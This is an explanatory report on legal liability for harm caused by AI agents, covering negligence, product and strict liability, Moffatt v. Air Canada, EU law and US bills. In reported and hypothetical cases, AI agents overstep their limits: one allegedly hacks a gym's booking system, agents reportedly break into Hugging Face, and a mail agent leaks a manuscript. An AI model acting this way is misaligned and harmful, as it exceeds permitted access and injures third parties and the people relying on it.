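To win a negligence case, the injured person must usually prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

The leaked manuscript is a poor example of a negligence case because, in American law, people generally have no duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss or distress unless the parties have a special relationship, such as a contract. The collaborator would probably do better to sue for breach of contract or confidence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives an example with physical harm, in which a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, the agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies.

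| What the family must prove | Against the developer | Against the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A reasonable developer would expect a scheduling agent to be able to injure patients | The hospital must take care of its patients |
| Breach | Too little testing with urgent cases, no safeguard for them, or no warning to hospitals | A poor choice of agent, no review of its changes, or no response to earlier errors |
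| Causation | Better testing or a safeguard would have prevented the death | A doctor who reviewed the list would have restored the patient's place in time |
| Damage | The death | The death |

A court judges the developer and the deployer each by its own conduct, so it may find both, one or neither negligent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. A hospital that would check a new clerk's work should therefore check the agent's. If several companies helped build the agent, the duty of each depends on what it did.

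To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the breach, which resembles Parker and colleagues' test for passive responsibility. Under that test, neither party counts as a cause if each one's carelessness was enough to cause the harm by itself. Courts often make an exception in such cases, though whether the exception applies is less settled when both parties failed to act. The harm must also be closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless.

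### The Hand formula

Reasonable care does not require people to eliminate every risk. Fathom, an AI policy group, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily negligent, unlike speeding at night on a winding residential road. Courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome a precaution would have been. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

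B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the developer could spend $20,000 on a safeguard that stops the agent from postponing urgent patients. Without it, there is a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss during the year. The expected loss is 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000, so the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1,000 and the developer may leave the safeguard out. Even if a patient then dies, the developer is not negligent, although jurors who know about the death may find it hard to believe the risk was so small.

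Most precautions only reduce a risk, and for these P should be the reduction in probability. A safeguard that halved the 0.5% chance would reduce the expected loss by $25,000, so it would still be worth buying.

With these figures, the developer is negligent if the probability was above 0.2%, since 0.002 × $10 million = $20,000. The parties may roughly agree on the cost of the safeguard and the value of a life lost, but are likely to disagree about the probability. Harbour records could show how often barges break loose, but a new agent has only a short record, and an update may make even that out of date.

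Even extensive testing can leave the probability of a fatal error uncertain. Suppose the developer simulated 500 years of hospital scheduling and saw no fatal errors. By a standard rule of thumb, the yearly probability could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 simulated years without a fatal error, and the simulation would have to resemble a real hospital. The family could therefore truthfully say that the tests had not shown the agent to be safe enough, even if the developer had never seen the error. The court might then have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested more.

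In practice, jurors rarely calculate anything. California's standard instruction asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

### Foreseeing the type of harm

The developer may argue that it could not have foreseen the unusual series of errors that led to the patient's death. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that such unpredictability makes existing tort principles harder to apply. But according to Abungu, Herbosch and the law professor Gabriel Weil think that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. A developer of scheduling software can foresee that a patient may wait too long.

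Abungu agrees, and proposes a change to American negligence law. Courts in some states examine foreseeability closely when deciding whether the defendant had a duty, which can end a case early. Abungu wants these courts to accept, when deciding on duty, that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding on breach and causation, so developers would not have to pay for every freak accident. The proposal covers only personal injury.

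Abungu reasons that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so they should not escape liability because their systems are unpredictable. This is convincing if a more predictable design was available, such as a fixed rule that urgent patients keep their places. It is less convincing if nobody knows how to make an equally capable model predictable, though the developer could still have chosen not to release the model. Even if the type of harm was foreseeable, the jury must still decide whether it was likely enough to justify the precaution.

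Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes another way to help claimants. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the jury could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow such inferences when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. This seems fair, since the developer has most of the evidence. The proposal would help less in the hospital case if a careful human could have made the same scheduling error.

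### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a Canadian small-claims decision about a deployer. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

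The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, so Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss. The tribunal also found that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

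Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but they were the tribunal's interpretation of its argument. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

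Negligence is about conduct, but Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the tribunal did not discuss how anyone had tested it. In practice, an error that the airline did not explain was enough for a finding of negligence. A deployer that presented evidence about its chatbot and how it was tested might do better. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so it is weak evidence of what higher courts would decide. It also does not address the liability of the chatbot's developer, who was not a party.

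### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

A regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries shown with search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because the summaries contained claims that did not appear in the cited pages, and because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves.

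The court granted an interim injunction ordering Google not to repeat the claims. German courts can grant such orders without proof of fault, so the ruling does not show that Google was careless or that it owes damages. Because Google was both developer and deployer, the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's reply that the summaries are meant to "reflect" information already on the web. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal by mid-June. Vetrugno lists similar decisions from three other German courts, one of which has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The German legal position could therefore still change.

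### Claims that depend less on carelessness

Claimants sometimes have alternatives to negligence.

| Claim | Whom it mainly reaches | What the court examines |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any careless developer or deployer | The defendant's conduct |
| Product liability | The developer and sellers | The product's design and warnings, or whether it was as safe as people expect |
| Vicarious liability | An employer and, by analogy, a deployer | What the worker did wrong, regardless of the employer's own care |
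| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries out the activity; in most proposals for AI, the developer | Whether the danger led to harm, regardless of care |

### Product liability

An injured person can sue the maker of a product for a manufacturing defect, a defective design or an inadequate warning. A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, usually affects only some copies of a product. An AI agent's faults are more likely to affect every copy, so most claims would concern design or warnings.

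In California, if a claimant proves that a product's design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, and what a safer design would have cost. This is much like the Hand formula, but uncertainty about the probability of harm hurts the developer, who has the burden of proof. Some courts also ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect, which is closer to judging the outcome.

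A developer that knows its agent sometimes overlooks urgent patients should warn hospitals. Ayres and Balkin add that a warning does not excuse careless design, and that designers should keep updating their systems as new problems appear. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case about a drug company as an example of duties after sale. The court said that reasonable care may require a warning, then a stronger warning, and finally withdrawal from the market. A developer that can update the agent for every customer at once will have little excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed.

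It is uncertain whether AI agents count as products. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that American courts have typically treated software as a service. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

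Ramakrishnan has reservations about treating AI models as products. A harmful tendency may emerge in training without anyone having designed it. Harm may also result from poor testing, or from an employee who misses signs of misuse, and neither is exactly a design flaw. Product liability also usually covers only products that are sold or distributed, so it may not cover an agent that a developer uses internally. The hospital would usually escape product liability too, because it uses the agent but does not sell it.

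### Vicarious liability and the missing legal person

If a human clerk carelessly postpones the heart patient, the hospital must generally compensate the family even if it trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. This *vicarious liability* is strict for the employer, but it applies only if the employee did something wrong in the course of the job.

The family loses this claim if the hospital uses software, because courts treat software as a tool. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law requires an agent to be a person, so the hospital cannot be vicariously liable for what an AI agent does.

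Several writers would apply the rules by analogy. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) considers it a fallacy to treat AI systems as agents without principals, the people for whom agents act. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay 2026) separates the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from the question of who its actions are attributed to. Courts could then attribute an agent's conduct to a person or company without giving the agent any rights.

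Ramakrishnan sees three main difficulties:

- **The agent may stray from its job.** An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud an unrelated person. Employers are usually not liable for what employees do outside their work.
- **It may be unclear when software is negligent.** Courts could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all doctors use that model, the comparison will always favour it.
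- **The agent may be careful when its developer is not.** A model might tell someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe because the developer gave it a bad database. The model may have had no reason to distrust the database, but the developer should still be liable if it was careless.

These examples show that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence, but the law could use both. Vicarious liability would also help the victims of a fraud, who may be unable to recover a purely financial loss from a careless developer under existing negligence rules. Ramakrishnan would solve this by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. That duty would still not help the heart patient's family if both the developer and the hospital were careful, even though the hospital would have had to pay if a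 human clerk had made the same mistake.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

*Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil) argues for treating the most advanced AI much like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do either must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Under American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer would therefore be liable only if it could have foreseen the danger, but would not escape liability by having been careful.

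Scheduling agents and mail agents almost certainly do not qualify today. Ramakrishnan notes that courts usually apply the rule to people who use something dangerous, not to those who sell it, and that an activity in common use cannot qualify under the most recent restatement of American tort law. AI models with dangerous abilities may also become common. Legislators could change the rule, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable.

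### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Many laws depend on what somebody intended, but Ayres and Balkin argue that AI agents have no intentions. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation, for example, must prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If courts required the same proof about a language model, its makers could never be liable. Ayres and Balkin want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and to hold the people behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care.

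Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual state of mind partly to protect their freedom, because people who fear being punished for innocent mistakes may stop speaking, and that today's AI programs have no such freedom. Ramakrishnan disagrees that AI agents lack intentions, because agents pursue goals, but he also wants courts to focus on what the developer did. Ayres and Balkin's approach determines whose conduct matters, but not how strict the law should be. They favour negligence for defamation and allow stricter standards elsewhere.

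Weil wants strict liability for a class of harms from advanced AI. In a summary of his proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he argues that developers take too many risks because much of the harm falls on other people. Negligence law does not fully solve this, because the injured person must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil says that under current law, not building or deploying the system does not count as such a precaution. Similarly, a lorry driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but courts ask only whether the driver was careful, not whether the trip was worthwhile.

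Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to release a dangerous product at all, as the Pennsylvania court accepted for drugs. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is a good reply where the risks of releasing a model outweigh the benefits. But if the benefits are greater, the release is reasonable and the people it harms receive nothing under negligence law, whereas strict liability would compensate them. Fairness between the injured person and the developer, which Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside, is the best reason to favour Weil's view in such cases.

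Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about safe doses of a medicine, it might train the model to refuse such questions, even though most people who ask them would benefit from an answer. Weil proposes that governments subsidise beneficial AI, but a general subsidy would not make the developer any more willing to answer questions about doses, and a separate subsidy for each kind of answer would be very hard to run.

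### Harms too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers a better incentive if a disaster would bankrupt them. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected loss under strict liability, which cannot exceed its assets.

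| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, but the comprehensive one is much better for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and reduces expected harm by a further $800 million.

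Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if it were certain courts would accept this as reasonable care, since paying $50 million with no liability is better than paying $60 million. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive programme. That costs $200 million, so a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts require less care than they should. Concern for its reputation might lead the developer to do more.

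Weil proposes two other remedies for harms that nobody could pay for. One is mandatory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer also has to satisfy an insurer before proceeding. The other is *punitive damages*, payments beyond compensation, which courts would add in smaller cases whose causes are related to a possible catastrophe. For example, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion. If there is also a 10% chance of a smaller, related accident, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer face the full risk in advance. Weil acknowledges that current law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts have never based them on harm that did not happen. He also accepts that they would not work well for catastrophes that come without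 smaller accidents first.

### When to set rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules that authorities set and enforce in advance. He identified four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** Rules are more attractive if the authorities understand the risks and precautions better than the people who create the risks.
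- **Ability to pay.** Rules are more attractive if the harm could exceed what those responsible can pay.
- **Likelihood of a lawsuit.** Rules are more attractive if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or is hard to trace.
- **Administrative costs.** Liability is often cheaper, because courts become involved only after harm, whereas authorities have to supervise everyone.

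Developers usually know more about their agents than a government does, which is a reason to favour liability. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A test report that reveals a danger may help prevent harm, but a claimant could also use it to prove that the developer knew about the danger.

Liability should work fairly well in the hospital case, since the family is likely to learn of the death and the hospital or its insurer can probably pay. It works badly in the case of the student whose meetings the mail agent kept declining, since the student would have little to gain from suing even after discovering the pattern. A rule requiring deployers to check regularly for such patterns would help more. For catastrophes, a developer's inability to pay is a strong reason for setting rules in advance.

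Shavell thought it often best to combine rules with liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but also considers advance regulation urgently necessary. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) thinks tort law should remain central rather than only fill gaps until such regulation arrives. Weil's reason is that tort law directly addresses the danger developers impose on others.

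## Statutes and bills that assign responsibility in advance

In a negligence case, a hospital learns how closely it should have watched its scheduling agent only when a court decides, perhaps years after a patient died. A legislature can set that standard in advance and also specify who must pay if something still goes wrong. Duff's thesis that people answer for how they handled their earlier duties is easier to apply when those duties are written down, because nobody has to infer them from the accident.

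We can compare these laws by asking who must do what before any harm occurs, who pays afterwards, and whether taking care is a defence. Few settle all three. The EU deals with duties and compensation in separate laws, and several American bills cover only one of the two.

### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its most demanding duties to *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and emergency triage. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not its degree of autonomy. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a person approves each step. The research leader's mail agent probably is not, although it sends dozens of messages an hour on its own.

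The Act divides duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Appoint overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
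| Normal use | Manage risks, test the system and write instructions | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Problems | Watch for faults after sale, correct them and report serious incidents | Suspend a system that appears dangerous and tell the provider |

The deployer's oversight duty addresses van de Poel and Sand's worry about an administrator who is named overseer without the means to do the job. A hospital that appoints such a person breaks the law even if the agent never makes a mistake. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. This second duty may not achieve much if people approve nearly everything, as Claude Code users did.

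Six months is a short time to keep logs. A patient's family may not learn that software changed the operating list until a year later, and by then the hospital may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

The Act also creates something like legal answerability. For many kinds of high-risk system, deployers must tell people when they use the system to make or assist decisions about them. If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, without having to show that anyone was careless. The student whose meetings the mail agent kept declining would benefit from this right but probably would not have it, because arranging meetings is not on the high-risk list.

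These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that the EU had begun enforcing other parts of the Act, including rules on disclosing certain AI interactions and labelling AI-generated content.

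Once the Act's duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount, so care can reduce a fine. The money goes to the state, and the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

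A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then usually stops being treated as the provider, but must still supply information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The change of purpose matters most for agents, because the same agent can do many jobs. Suppose the research leader tells the mail agent to read 200 job applications and pick the best five. On a literal reading, that instruction could make the university the provider of a high-risk hiring system, with duties to test it, document it and manage its risks. The university has no access to the model, so it could not do most of this properly, but it could decline to use the agent for hiring, which is probably what the legislators wanted.

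The rule follows the idea that whoever creates a risk should guard against it. But the rule works only if the person typing the instruction knows about it. A leader who has never heard of the AI Act would be a good example of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive assigns liability for some of the harm that AI agents cause. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

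The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer could not avoid liability by saying that its lift had changed its own settings, as in Matthias's example. It also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

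Developers hold most of the evidence about how an agent works, and the directive deals with this in two ways. The first is disclosure. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. The second is a set of presumptions, which the developer may try to rebut. Courts must presume a defect if:

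- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

Under the directive's presumption about safety rules, a breach of a duty that the AI Act sets in advance makes it easier to win compensation after harm occurs. Suppose a triage agent lacks the logging function that the Act will require, and a patient dies after a long wait. The court can presume that the agent was defective, and the developer would have to prove otherwise without the log that might have helped it. The directive's preamble mentions missing logging functions.

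Ordinary care is not a defence, but a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The developer's own failure to foresee the defect is not enough, because the test is what anyone could have known. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It could still matter for AI agents, since researchers often cannot explain in detail why a model behaved as it did. A court would have to decide whether a defect was discoverable if more testing might have revealed it.

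The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The collaborator whose manuscript leaked would therefore get nothing under it, and neither would the student who lost supervision. (Nor would the executive who missed a meeting because of the lift.)

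The directive mostly does not cover deployers unless they substantially modify the product. A hospital that buys an agent without defects and never checks its work may be liable for negligence under national law, but the directive would not help claimants in that case.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so someone who sues a careless deployer must rely on national rules of proof. This is a strange result for EU law, given how many duties the AI Act places on deployers.

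### California's ban on blaming the agent

Under California's AB 316, if a plaintiff claims that AI caused them harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The law sets no standard of care and creates no new claim. The law firm Jones Walker notes that defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The developer of the scheduling agent could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but could use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

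AB 316 therefore probably changes few outcomes, especially since courts already treat AI systems as tools. Its main value may be to stop defendants from using an agent's independence as an excuse as agents grow more capable. It also fits the philosophers' point that an agent's part in a harm need not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

### The American dispute over lawsuits and new rules

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The Trump administration says it prefers liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. David Sacks, who formerly led White House AI policy, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

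On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force did not specify the consequences for developers who fail to do so. She also reports that legal experts doubt existing product liability and cybersecurity law is strong enough. She adds that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between them and the people who deploy their agents.

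According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a human could be prosecuted. He makes a similar case in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) and calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

A minor incident in Australia, which Axios describes, helps explain how this could happen. A man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another customer's place. Suppose the same thing happened in the United States:

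1. The user wanted a place in the class and had no idea that the agent would hack anything. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent.
2. The developer did not intend the hack either.
3. The agent cannot be guilty, because it is not a legal person.
4. The customer who lost the place suffered no injury or property damage, and negligence law often gives strangers no claim for purely financial loss.

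The gym might have better claims than the customer, particularly if the hack damaged its system, and one of the companies might have broken a contract. Weil's warning therefore applies to some acts and victims rather than to every rogue agent. But if an agent emptied bank accounts in the same way, the losses could be far larger than the price of a fitness class.

The administration's position also has a gap, because liability can replace safety rules only if the law makes somebody liable. Where it does not, Congress would have to pass a new law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. But he thinks negligence claims can lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

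Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Republican Senator Josh Hawley's call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley is a sponsor of two of the liability bills below. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any still unpassed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

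### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by agents

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

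According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, the bill would make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. The bill would amend the federal hacking law and let both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general prosecute. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

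Under these tests, the man who wanted a fitness class would not be liable, but the developer might be. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills before release, so they could rarely deny knowing about those skills. A developer that skipped this testing would probably fall under "should have known". Ramakrishnan worried about the advantage of not investigating a risk, which this standard reduces. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

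The bill would thus give developers a fairly clear duty in advance, but only for hacking. Because care would remain a defence, a developer with good safeguards would not be liable under the bill if its agent broke into the booking system anyway, and the customer might still have nobody to sue.

### Trahan's draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would remove that defence. On 7 October 2026, the Targeted News Service carried her announcement of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft released for comment. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

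Third parties need this help more than customers do. The man with the agent has a contract with its provider and can read the terms, complain or switch to another company, but the person who lost a place in the class never chose to deal with the agent.

The CLAIM Act comes closest to what Weil has proposed. Ramakrishnan's objection that developers who had to pay for every harm might make their models refuse useful requests would also apply to it. The objection is weaker for an agent that hacks a booking system than for a model that answers questions about medicine doses, because few people benefit from unauthorised hacking.

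### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley's other bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*, 2025), is broader. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

A developer would be liable if it:

- failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
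- broke an express promise about the product; or
- supplied a product in an "unreasonably dangerous" defective condition.

For a design claim, the claimant must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The heart patient's family could offer as an alternative a fixed rule that urgent patients keep their places. For a claim about warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that nobody designs the tendencies that emerge in training.

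The last kind of claim is strict, so the developer is liable for a dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous", and it requires an alternative design only for the claims about care. Claimants would presumably prefer the strict claim, and courts would have to decide how much it differs from the others. If courts found a product unreasonably dangerous only when a safer design was available, a developer's care would matter again in practice.

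The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and some emotional distress. The collaborator could therefore sue the mail agent's developer over the leaked manuscript if the agent was defective or the developer had been careless. As in the EU, breaking a safety rule would count against the developer. The American bill is harsher because the court must treat the product as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, while in the EU the developer can rebut the presumption. Complying with safety rules would help the developer's case but would not guarantee success.

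Deployers have much less responsibility under the bill. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system, or when it intentionally misuses the system and thereby causes the harm. A hospital that uses its agent for scheduling, as the developer intended, does neither, so it would not be liable under the bill even if it never looked at the agent's operating lists. The family could probably still sue the hospital for negligence, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

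However, a careful deployer may have to pay if the developer is bankrupt, or is abroad and outside the court's reach. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but this is unlikely to work if the developer is bankrupt. If the developer can be sued and can pay, and the deployer is not otherwise liable, the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer. This gives hospitals a reason to buy agents from solvent companies that can be sued. The rule would also help when a business builds an agent on a freely available model and nobody knows which company should pay, a problem that Axios raises.

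Two other provisions concern timing. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, so those who learn late that an agent was involved would not lose their claim. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the *AI LEAD Act*, the law would also apply to new lawsuits even if the harm and the conduct behind it came before the law. This is not too troubling for most claims, because state law already required developers to take reasonable care. But a developer that took every precaution could become strictly liable for something it did when no such rule existed, which is difficult to reconcile with Duff's thesis.

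### Bills about records, certification and shutdown

Other bills focus on what people must do beforehand. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover testing agents, verifying what they do and logging their actions in tamper-proof records. The bill also calls on organisations to keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents.

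The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill does not specify who pays for harm, but its standards could affect lawsuits. A claimant could argue that a reasonable hospital would have followed the published standard, and a hospital that had followed it could use this as evidence of care. An inventory would also show whose agent was involved, since uncertainty about this can hold up a claim.

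Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill imposes these duties on the agents "and, effectively, their providers". This resembles O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal, in which an agent's duties serve mainly as a standard for judging the people behind it. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and certification by a recognised body would create a presumption that they had complied.

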